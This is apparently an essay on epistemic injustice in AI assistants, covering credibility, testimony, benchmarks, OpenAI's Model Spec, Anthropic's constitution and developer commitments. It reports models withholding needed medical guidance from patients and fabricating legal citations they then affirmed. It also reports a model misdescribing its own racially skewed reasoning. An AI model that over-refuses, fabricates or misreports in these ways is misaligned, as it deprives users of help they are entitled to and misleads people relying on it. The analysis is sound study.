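A discriminating reply might read: "You have aching thighs, you say two doctors fobbed you off, and you think atorvastatin is the cause. The pain needs attention whatever the cause. Atorvastatin can cause muscle pain, so your suspicion is reasonable. But in trials, people on dummy pills reported muscle pain almost as often, so it could easily be something else. When did you start the tablets, and when did the ache begin? Did either doctor examine you or take blood? You could ask for a creatine kinase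 test, which checks for muscle damage, and ask whether a supervised break from the drug makes sense. I'd advise against stopping it on your own. If you become very weak or your urine turns dark, you need medical help the same day."

| Ruth's claim | What she is in a position to know | How the last reply treats it | What could change that |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pain is real | She feels it | Accepts it | Very little, such as clear evidence that she is lying |
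| Two doctors fobbed her off | What they said and did in front of her, but not always why | Keeps her words, attributes them to her, and asks what happened | A letter showing that one of them had ordered tests |
| Atorvastatin caused it | When the pain began, which is evidence about the cause | Treats it as a plausible hypothesis and suggests how to test it | The timing, the blood test and the effect of a break |

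The claims are also independent. If the drug turns out not to have caused her ache, the ache is still real, even if it came from expecting side effects. The doctors may also still have dismissed her.

### What the rules require, and at what cost

The assistant may change its answer because of Ruth's age, since the risk of muscle problems from statins rises with age, but not because of her schooling. It may explain the blood test more simply to someone who asks for that, as long as the reply still mentions the test.

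A user's stated occupation is harder to handle. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) discusses IatroBench, a benchmark by Gringras. Part of it presented 22 clinical cases to five models, each case once as a patient's question and once as a physician's consultation. The models gave the physician more complete guidance, although the clinical facts were identical. In the example that motivated the benchmark, a psychiatrist received detailed instructions for reducing a dose safely, while a patient with the same problem received a generic referral. The benchmark's scenarios describe people for whom the usual referral had already failed or wasn't available, so advice to see a professional didn't help them.

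Karnatak and colleagues conclude that any difference based on professional status must be explicit and justified. That standard seems right. If the assistant tells the patient that it has left out the schedule because it can't tell whether anyone is monitoring her, she can answer that her doctor is. She may be lying, and letting honest patients answer means accepting some harm from lies.

Matched prompts can test this rule if researchers write down in advance which traits are relevant to each question and use a competent grader. In IatroBench, an automated judge found no harm from withheld help in 73% of replies that a physician had rated as harmful. A company that has a model grade its refusals could easily conclude that they are safe.

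Restating a claim lets the user catch a misreading before the assistant builds on it. Doing so in every reply would be tiresome, and some messages, such as a request for the boiling point of ethanol, contain no claim to restate. The rule matters when the assistant is about to disagree, summarise, or write on the user's behalf. Researchers could test it by asking users whether the restatement matches what they meant. They could also ask someone who has seen only the restatement to list its claims, then check the list against the original message for omissions. The main risk is that restating an accusation can sound like endorsing it, which is why the reply to Ruth includes "you say".

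The rule about reasons for doubt needs an exception. Dutilh Novaes (2020), in *The Role of Trust in Argumentation*, asks whether dismissing an argument outright because one distrusts its source breaks an epistemic norm or can be justified. It is hard to justify for an argument, since the listener can examine the reasons, but the source does matter for testimony. It is fair to point out that a witness was asleep at the time, or that a man praising a supplement sells it. So the rule has to allow reasons about this speaker's situation in relation to the question, and exclude reasons about the type of person she is, such as "people your age often imagine side effects".

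Researchers can test this by swapping in a speaker of a different background and checking whether the stated reason still applies. They must also compare the verdicts, because GPT-5.6 Luna wrote that race had no effect on its estimate and then set aside a Black professor's report. However, an assistant that refuses to use a true and relevant generalisation about a group will be wrong slightly more often.

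The distinction between experience and cause has the cleanest test of the seven. Researchers could write twenty messages that report the same ache and change only the suspected cause, from a drug known to produce it to a neighbour's wi-fi router. The assistant should accept the ache equally in every message and judge the cause by the evidence. A dismissive assistant would doubt the ache more as the suspected causes got stranger, while a flattering one would agree that the router was to blame.

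The words "not automatically" matter in this rule because people often do know the cause. A woman who has burned her hand on a pan doesn't need an assistant to suggest other explanations. The rule also helps people who invent pain to obtain opioids, so a system that controls prescriptions would need checks that an assistant giving information does not.

Ruth may find it useful to learn that doctors speak of "statin-associated muscle symptoms". Razeghi regards a model's output as a candidate reading that guides action only when a person takes it up, and a term the assistant offers should have the same status. Offering the term may not be enough, because Ruth could know it and still not dare to use it in front of a doctor who has already dismissed her. In *Hermeneutical Injustice and Epistemic Basing Failure*, the philosopher Bondy describes people who have reasons available but are unable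 or unwilling to appeal to them when they deliberate or argue. An assistant could help Ruth more by drafting two sentences for her to read out.

The assistant should ask the user before it changes what her sentences claim. It can correct her spelling in a letter without permission unless she has said to leave it alone. It does need permission to change "fobbed me off" to "we did not reach a shared understanding", because that removes what she says the doctors did. Karnatak and colleagues propose "calibrated friction", meaning that an interface should slow people down more as the risk of relying on its output rises. Translation into official terms could follow the same principle. If an assistant is working alone on a long task and can't stop to ask, it can keep the user's term and put the official one beside it.

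A single test covers both rules about concepts. A simulated user declines a term the assistant offered and then asks for a letter, and researchers count the letters that use the term anyway. Following these rules makes replies longer and adds interruptions, which many users will dislike. Offering concepts at all is also risky, because a fluent assistant can talk someone into the wrong one.

The last rule depends on telling evidence from insistence. Suppose the assistant begins by giving atorvastatin a 10% chance of being the cause. Ruth then says that the ache began in both thighs three weeks after her first tablet, which we can suppose is three times likelier if the drug is responsible. Later, a supervised break relieves the ache, which is four times likelier if the drug is responsible. The odds become

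$$\frac{0.10}{0.90} \times 3 \times 4 \approx 1.33$$

so the assistant should have moved from 10% to 25% after the first report and to about 57% after the second. If she had only repeated in capitals that she knew it was the drug, it should have stayed close to 10%. (The figures are invented.) Researchers could run the same conversation with each continuation and compare how far the assistant moves.

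Sometimes a user's question should be enough to make a model reconsider, even if the user offers no new evidence. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case that Karnatak and colleagues analyse, two American lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, and it assured him that they were, although his question was a reason to check.

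Karnatak and colleagues argue that success on one of their conditions for a trustworthy system can't make up for failure on another. The same is true of the rules here. An assistant that restates Ruth's message perfectly but gives her a worse answer than her doctor would get does not earn partial credit, so a company should report a result for each rule and not an average. Karnatak and colleagues also concede that large-scale testing methods are least developed for resistance to epistemic injustice.

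### Distrusting one's own distrust

These rules are of little use to a hearer who can't tell when a doubt is unfair. Bondy (2010), in *Argumentative Injustice*, suggests what such a hearer should do. We judge most arguments quickly, he thinks, and partly by whether they leave us feeling satisfied. This usually works, but a prejudice about the speaker can produce the feeling too. His remedy, which he adapts from the philosopher Karen Jones, is "metadistrust", a distrust of one's own inclination to trust or doubt. It has two parts:

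- If you are prejudiced against the speaker and the argument strikes you as weak, look for reasons against the part that bothers you. If you find none, accept the argument.
- If you are prejudiced in the speaker's favour and the argument strikes you as strong, look for reasons that support it. If you find none, ask for some.

A hearer who looks for a good reason to doubt and finds one should keep doubting. Bondy accepts that this slows conversation down, but thinks it is worthwhile. An assistant would need some extra computing and would reply slightly later.

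Bondy rejects two simpler policies. The first is to assume that you are wrong whenever someone from a stereotyped group says something that seems odd to you, which would reverse the prejudice instead of neutralising it. The second is to add "bonus points" to arguments from people you are prejudiced against. Bondy objects that you would have to know how far your judgment was skewed, and in that case you would already know what the argument was worth.

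His objection to bonus points doesn't quite hold for assistants, because researchers can measure an average discount without knowing the worth of any particular report. But Luna's results in the urn game show that bonus points would fail anyway. At high effort, its average estimate of reliability was 0.09 lower for Black speakers than for white speakers, so the obvious bonus is 0.09. For Black speakers' reports, this would raise the estimate from 0.50 to 0.59 where Luna had set the report aside, and the average from 0.85 to 0.94 for the rest. The true figure was 0.80, so the estimates for Black speakers would still be wrong even though their average would match that for white speakers. Metadistrust addresses the cause of the gap. When the model reached 0.50, it would look for a reason to disregard that particular report and, if it found none, would assess the speaker as it assesses others.

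Applying the policy to a language model raises some difficulties. A person who looks for reasons to doubt a claim may find none, but a model can produce a plausible reason to doubt nearly anything, as one did when it marked down correct arithmetic by a pupil called Ebony. So a reason should count only if it would count against the same claim from anyone. Instructions can also backfire, as they did with Luna, so a developer who writes metadistrust into a system prompt should expect unintended results.

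The rule "If you find none, accept" is also too generous outside Bondy's setting, since he had in mind speakers who offer arguments. If Ruth had blamed a drug so new that the assistant knew nothing about it, the lack of counter-evidence would not show that she was right. The assistant would only need to believe her as much as it would believe anyone else with the same evidence.

### Whether special correction is unequal treatment

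Under Bondy's policy, a speaker gets a second hearing only if the audience is prejudiced against her. Someone might object that this treats people differently because of their group, which the theory of epistemic injustice was meant to condemn. In the abstract of an earlier manuscript, listed on PhilPeople, Bondy himself called the proposal an indirect "affirmative action" plan. The published paper distinguishes it from direct affirmative action.

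The objection fails if equal treatment means giving the same evidence the same weight, whoever offers it. A hearer who discounts what one group says is already treating people unequally. Correcting for that discount ends the unequal treatment without favouring the group.

The objection is much stronger when nobody has measured the fault. At low effort, GPT-5.6 Terra set aside white speakers' reports more often than Black speakers', so a correction designed for Luna would have made Terra less fair. Törnberg suspects that developers may already have overcorrected in this way for Black names. If developers base a correction on history alone, without measuring the model they are correcting, they may create a new credibility gap.

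Correcting for particular groups would also require the assistant to guess which group a user belongs to, often from her name or spelling. Such guesses are intrusive and often wrong. It is better to run the same check for everybody. Whenever an assistant is about to doubt a user, it can ask whether its reason would hold against the same claim from someone else. Software can do this in every conversation, which people don't have time to do. All users then get the same procedure, though it makes the most difference to those whom the assistant had been discounting. That unevenness is not a good objection, because repairing any fault that affects people unevenly has the same result.

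The universal check can't detect doubt that the assistant applies to everyone, such as disbelief of all reports of discrimination. Researchers can find that fault only by using cases in which they know the report is true.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic already ask of their models

Two companies have published long documents about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) ranks its instructions by authority. Nobody can override root rules, but operators and users can change many of the others. OpenAI admits that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. The version of 27 October 2025 already contains several of the seven rules in some form.

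Fairness is a root rule. In its example, a user asks the assistant to mark a proof by Mike out of five and then an identical proof by Maria, and the assistant must give both the same mark. The rule covers helping users make decisions, and it allows exceptions that the law or the context requires, such as age limits. Mike and Maria are not the users, so the example doesn't cover an assistant that believes a user less, or gives her worse answers, because of who she is.

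The Spec's examples also distinguish what users experience from what causes it. One user says they get dizzy and can't see when they stand up too quickly, and asks what is wrong. OpenAI approves a reply in which the assistant explains the typical cause and when to see a doctor, and rejects the reply "You have orthostatic hypotension." Another user believes that newscasters can read their thoughts. In the approved reply, the assistant acknowledges that the user has noticed a link and asks about times when the newscasters mentioned nothing related to the user's thoughts, while in the rejected reply it says the idea makes perfect sense. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the aim of this guidance as acknowledging feelings "without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas".

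The Spec has much less about whose words a reply should use. An earlier version included an instruction to ask users clarifying questions when appropriate. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists this among the guidelines, the lowest level of authority, which context alone is enough to override. The instruction is general and doesn't address translation. The closest passage in the October 2025 version covers sensitive topics, where the assistant should avoid subjective terms "unless quoting directly or citing specific sources". Under that exception, a neutral summary of Grace's dispute could quote her word "discrimination". When she asks for a complaint in her own name, the reply doesn't need to be neutral, since under the Spec, models should argue for a side on request.

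Some of the Spec's instructions are in tension with the seven rules. Under the Spec, the assistant should give each perspective on a topic attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence. Evidence is the right standard, but a concept developed by a small community will have little acceptance almost by definition. OpenAI softens this instruction by asking models to describe less mainstream traditions with respect and proper context.

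A second conflict comes from operators. In one example, an operator tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user who asks whether the assistant believes in affirmative action is then simply told no, and may never learn about the instruction. Similarly, a private clinic could presumably instruct its assistant to describe every complaint as a misunderstanding.

OpenAI also limits how far a user's arguments can move the assistant. In another example, a user asks for sexually explicit writing, and the assistant says the user has made a really good case and agrees to help. OpenAI marks this as a violation because users must not be able to talk a model into reinterpreting its policies. The assistant can still change its mind about atorvastatin. The limit becomes a problem when the policy itself contains an unfair assumption about users, but even then the assistant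 can admit that the argument is good while declining to act on it.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec, and an update of 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". False premises need different handling from unsupported ones. For example, Ruth's claim that her thighs ache is the best-founded statement in her message, even though she has no document to support it.

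The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies more on the model's judgment than on worked examples. It asks Claude to be honest when the truth is unwelcome, avoid flattery, and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. It also counts condescension about what users can handle as a failure. This agrees with the seven rules, but the constitution's preference for neutral terms can conflict with keeping the user's words.

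The constitution also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the reply that would be best for all of them together. This favours giving the same answer to everyone who sends the same message. But it means that an honest nurse who asks about a lethal dose gets the reply that is best for everyone who might ask, which may not be the best one for the nurse.

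## Commitments for developers on data, testing and participation

An honest nurse who gets a guarded reply about lethal doses had no say in the rule behind it, the text the model learned from, the tests it passed before release, or what the company stores about her. Developers decide all of this before she uses the assistant, so better replies depend on how they make those decisions.

### Asking a group what discredits it

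Kay and colleagues outline a way to find out whether a model repeats stories that discredit a particular group:

1. Researchers ask members of the group which popular narratives undermine them, particularly online.
2. They turn these narratives into prompts and check whether the model repeats them. Human or automated testers can then try many variations.
3. They take the outputs back to the group, whose members judge whether each one is a testimonial injustice and how serious it is.

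The last step matters because a company's own raters may not see what is wrong with a reply. Suppose Nigerian care workers say that managers often describe them as quick to take offence. Researchers then ask a model to help a manager answer a complaint like Grace's, and it suggests assuring the worker that nobody meant any harm. A rater who doesn't know the stereotype may think the reply is kind, but the care workers would recognise the stereotype in it.

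This method tests what a model writes about a group. To test how an assistant treats the group's members when they speak, researchers could also ask members for true accounts that people tend to disbelieve. The researchers would send each account to the assistant several times, attributing it to a different speaker each time, then show members the replies without revealing which speaker got which. Members are well placed to say whether a reply is demeaning. Whether the assistant believed an account too little also depends on the evidence for it, so researchers would need to check the accounts first.

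Kay and colleagues also suggest searching training text for the narratives to find which websites contain most of them. But a search for similar text will also pick up articles that quote a slur to rebut it. A developer who deleted everything the search found would delete some of the group's own replies. Kay and colleagues want members of the group to check these results too.

They report no trial of either proposal, although they cite a study in which researchers consulted South Asian users about how image generators misrepresent their cultures. They admit that such methods are still little used in the AI industry, and that consultation may achieve nothing if the people in charge don't want to understand.

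Consultation can also burden the people consulted. Berenstain's term "epistemic exploitation" describes the unpaid work that marginalized people do when others expect them to explain their oppression. Companies can at least pay for this work and share the findings, so that the same few advocates don't have to answer every developer's questions. To show that the consultation is more than a token gesture, a company could announce beforehand which findings would delay a release.

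### Measuring who gets heard

Companies like to have a number to track. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, define an epistemic deficit as the distance between an ideal condition $I^*$ and the actual one $I$:

$$\Delta = |I^* - I|$$

For testimonial injustice, $I^*$ is the speaker's reliability and $I$ is the credibility the hearer gives. For contributory injustice, the deficit is the part of a marginalized group's concepts that does not enter the shared stock. Quaresmini and colleagues call a deficit an injustice only when it is systematic and follows identity prejudice, so measuring a deficit is not enough to prove injustice.

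The formula ignores the direction of the error. If a speaker deserves a credibility of 0.6, the formula gives a deficit of 0.2 whether the hearer assigns her 0.4 or 0.8. A flattering assistant could therefore score the same as a dismissive one. Quaresmini and colleagues leave excess credibility to later work, but a test of assistants would have to record whether the assistant gave a speaker too much credibility or too little.

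To describe how unevenly a system treats people, they borrow indices from the economics of inequality. One is the Hoover index, where $\nu_i$ is what person $i$ receives, $\bar{\nu}$ is the average and $N$ is the number of people:

$$H = \frac{1}{2N\bar{\nu}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |\nu_i - \bar{\nu}|$$

Suppose four care workers each send an assistant an account with ten relevant points, and the replies take up 9, 9, 9 and 3 of them. The average is 7.5, and the differences from it are 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 4.5, which add up to 9. So

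$$H = \frac{9}{2 \times 4 \times 7.5} = 0.15$$

This means that 15% of the total would have to move from the first three women to the fourth to make them equal.

That interpretation suits the platforms Quaresmini and colleagues had in mind, such as a professional network that ranks posts, where attention to one person leaves less for others. But an assistant can take up all ten of the fourth woman's points without taking up fewer of anyone else's. The index also gives a perfect score of zero if the assistant takes up only three points in every reply, so an assistant that doubted all reports of discrimination equally would look fair. A developer should therefore also report the average shortfall from ten, which is 2.5 points in the first case and 7 in the second.

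Applying the measures to conversation would require further changes. Researchers would need matched prompts, because four different accounts might deserve different replies. They would also have to weight the points by importance, because a reply that drops the word "discrimination" but keeps nine details about the rota has taken up 90% of the points and missed the main one. They would have to rate the reliability of each statement rather than of the person making it, as Delia's case showed.

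Quaresmini and colleagues tested their indices on a simulated network of 100 people in two equal groups. Boosting the influence of a random half of the network made attention more unequal overall than boosting one group did, but boosting one group widened the gap between the groups far more. A company that tracked only overall inequality could therefore prefer the policy that discriminates more.

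Kay and colleagues warn that any algorithm that assigns credibility automatically risks committing testimonial injustice itself. The deficit formula carries this risk in practice because it requires a figure for the speaker's reliability. Researchers running a test can get that figure by writing reports they know to be true, but a company with a live product would have to score its users. A woman with a low score would then be at a disadvantage before she had said anything. Scoring the assistant's replies to test messages is much safer than scoring its users.

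### Who writes the rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to help write a model's principles. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how 1,002 American adults voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and added their own. They contributed 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275. Software then sorted the participants into opinion groups by how they had voted, and found two. Each statement $s$ received a score for "group-aware consensus":

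$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Multiplying the groups' rates of agreement penalizes statements that one group dislikes. A statement accepted by 95% of one group and 75% of the other scores 0.71, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. One accepted by 86% of each group scores 0.74 and becomes a principle.

This protects a minority only if it is large enough to form an opinion group. If 30 people from a small religious community belong to an opinion group of 500, and all 30 reject a statement that everyone else accepts, the statement still scores 0.94 and easily passes. A large group can also block a rule that would mainly help a small one.

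The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social dimensions than the one trained on Anthropic's own, and did equally well in language and maths. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively when it might otherwise have refused. This may be better than refusing, but the positive version could leave out the complaint of someone with a grievance. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely the model followed its principles.

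The participants also contradicted one another. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists examples from the project, such as a demand that AI always be "intensely honest" and another that it always consider people's feelings. Members of a marginalized group also disagree with one another, including about what to call themselves. No consultation will settle this, but an assistant can often avoid the problem by using the word the user chose. The group's advice then matters most for replies to people who haven't expressed a preference.

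OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) used a different method. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of several prompts. A model then ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The last topic bears directly on how an assistant should treat a user's mistaken beliefs.

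OpenAI adopted some of the changes that researchers and models had proposed based on the rankings, but did not check the final proposals with participants. It also chose the prompts and required participants to read English. The English requirement excluded many people like the less-educated non-native speakers for whom Claude 3 Opus performed worst in the biography experiment.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf. In the study, 746 people helped divide a budget for AI safety in three ways: by joining the discussion, by having an agent represent them, and by giving their views to a single AI. Most preferred to take part directly. On average, agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

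Agents could let people contribute to far more decisions than they have time for, and the discussions use aliases to hide status. But in nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents had more influence if they were instructed to write at length, be less cooperative or state preferences as numbers. Their influence also depended on the underlying model. People who know how to instruct an agent could therefore gain an advantage much like the one speakers get from using standard grammar. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it.

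All of these exercises leave the final decision with the company. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports Andy Hall's objection that Claude's constitution is not really a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a People's AI Constitution Council. Until some outside body has real power, a company could at least publish each proposal it rejects and explain why, so that participants can tell whether the company considered what they said.

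### Who controls a community's words

Much of what a model knows about a community comes from web text that developers collected without asking its members. Kay and colleagues favour data sovereignty, under which communities consent to the use of their accounts and help decide how others use them. They suggest that public trusts could look after shared data, and that developers could pay differently for different kinds of data.

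Control has to include the right to refuse, even when refusal makes an assistant less useful. If Akan elders withheld accounts of *sunsum*, an assistant would have less information about it and would give a worse reply to a Ghanaian student who wanted to discuss it. It is also unclear who could refuse on behalf of the millions of Akan people, some of whom would welcome a better-informed assistant.

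Withdrawing consent later is also difficult, because a trained model does not keep each document separately. It would be more practical to keep a community's explanations in a collection outside the model, which the assistant consults when a user brings up one of the community's terms, much as Queerbot already looks up books and other users' experiences. The community could then correct or remove an entry without waiting for the developer to train a new model. However, this would not undo anything the model had already learned from the web.

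The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal. Local organisations would look after AI systems whose answers show their sources and whose errors people can reverse, and users could take their data with them if they left. It cites Taiwan as a place where such practices already operate at state scale. Being able to leave with their data would give communities some bargaining power that consultation alone does not.

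### Checking for bias without profiling users

Kay and colleagues advise developers to use data about people's identity cautiously or not at all. An assistant that never learns a user's religion can't store it, leak it or bring it up in an unrelated conversation. But Lockwood (2026) points out in *Equity Bias* that removing race or gender from hiring data can hide discrimination that continues through postcodes and schools. Spelling and dialect can similarly reveal users' backgrounds to an assistant and affect how it treats them. A company that knows nothing about those backgrounds may be serving some users badly without being able to tell.

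The public consultation had this problem too. The survey company that recruited participants for Huang and colleagues did not track race, so the researchers could not use it to choose a representative sample.

Companies can avoid much of the conflict by keeping testing apart from ordinary use. Matched-prompt experiments need no information about real users. Where invented messages are too caricatured, a company can pay volunteers to contribute real ones and describe themselves, then keep this material separate from anyone's account. Volunteers won't represent everyone, and a person from a very small community may be recognisable even without a name. The tests will therefore miss some cases where the assistant discounts what a user says that a search of users' accounts would find, but that seems better than building a profile of every user.

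A developer can't stop a model from responding to correlations between spelling and schooling in ordinary use, but it can stop the product from saving a guess as a fact. A memory note should never read "user seems poorly educated". If a user's age matters to a question about statins, the assistant can ask for it and doesn't need to store the answer. Users should also be able to read and delete what the assistant has stored about them.

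### Contesting how the system understood you

For Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, who make epistemic justice a condition of meaningful human control over medical AI, it isn't enough that a human can intervene. A patient's reasons can't affect a decision if they never reach anyone who makes it, and epistemic injustice can block them in several ways:

- Staff or software may treat the patient only as a source of data, so nobody asks for what she alone knows.
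- After repeated dismissals, she may lose confidence in her ability to contribute.
- She may still be able to explain herself but hold back, as in testimonial smothering.

The main example is again NarxCare's opioid risk score. A hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis because of her high score, without letting her explain. It later turned out that her record included medication for her pet, which had affected the score. She could probably have corrected the mistake quickly if someone had shown her what the score was based on.

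The evidence for the three obstacles is uneven. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite research in which clinicians often cut off communication with patients after seeing a worrying score. They have no comparable evidence that patients hold back because of NarxCare, and say only that it is reasonable to assume so. Hummel replies that other values can outweigh epistemic justice, but that objection concerns the final decision, and a doctor with good grounds to refuse a prescription can still listen to the patient first.

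They also argue that taking part is not enough. Designers may invite patients to contribute and then recast what they say to fit the designers' own account of the problem, which advocates of "design justice" call extractive. Doctors can lack control too, because in many American states a doctor who prescribes opioids despite a high score from the software risks legal liability and the loss of a licence. Their power to overrule the software is therefore mostly nominal. A company that offers human review of an assistant's decisions should make sure that reviewers aren't penalised for disagreeing with the assistant.

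A right of reply matters most when other people rely on what an assistant wrote. If a personnel officer uses an assistant to summarise Grace's complaint, Grace should be able to read the summary, correct it and attach her original words. The file should keep both the summary and her corrections, since she could be wrong or dishonest. In an ordinary conversation, a button marked "that isn't what I said" would let users object without proving prejudice or writing a persuasive appeal. The developer could then look for patterns in the objections without knowing who made them, although people who have given up on being heard won't press the button.

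Lockwood goes further and argues that no AI system can be neutral, so developers should bring in more perspectives and leave the system's assumptions open to challenge. This is good advice on whose concepts a system uses, but more perspectives won't help it state the time limit for an employment claim correctly. Lockwood's example of a successful challenge concerns the algorithm that the exams regulator Ofqual used for A-level results during the pandemic. It systematically marked down students from lower-income schools, and officials admitted this only after widespread protest. Those students could compare grades with their classmates, whereas most people who use an assistant see only the replies they get.

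### Federal rules on neutrality

In the United States, some of these commitments may conflict with federal purchasing rules. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025), the July 2025 order requires language models that federal agencies buy to follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein stressed on Lawfare that the order covers only the models the government buys, so a company may sell a different one to the public. But maintaining separate models costs money, so some companies may prefer to apply the government's standard to all their models.

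The order is also part of a wider effort. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) describe procurement rules and actions by the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice that target the values in AI models. They argue that regulating the contents of a model's constitution raises First Amendment problems. In *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, published by Tech Policy Press, a critic says federal policy treats efforts to reduce bias as ideological interference. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had called state laws against algorithmic discrimination "ideological meddling".

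Removing an unwarranted discount fits well with truth-seeking. Conflicts with neutrality are more likely. A company might worry that consulting a marginalized group about its rules, or keeping the word "discrimination" in a complaint, would look like taking sides. It can defend keeping the word because the word is the user's own. Consultation is easier to defend when it leads to a measurable correction. If tests show that an assistant gives Delia more wrong answers than someone who spells well, fixing those errors improves accuracy, whatever anyone thinks of the politics.
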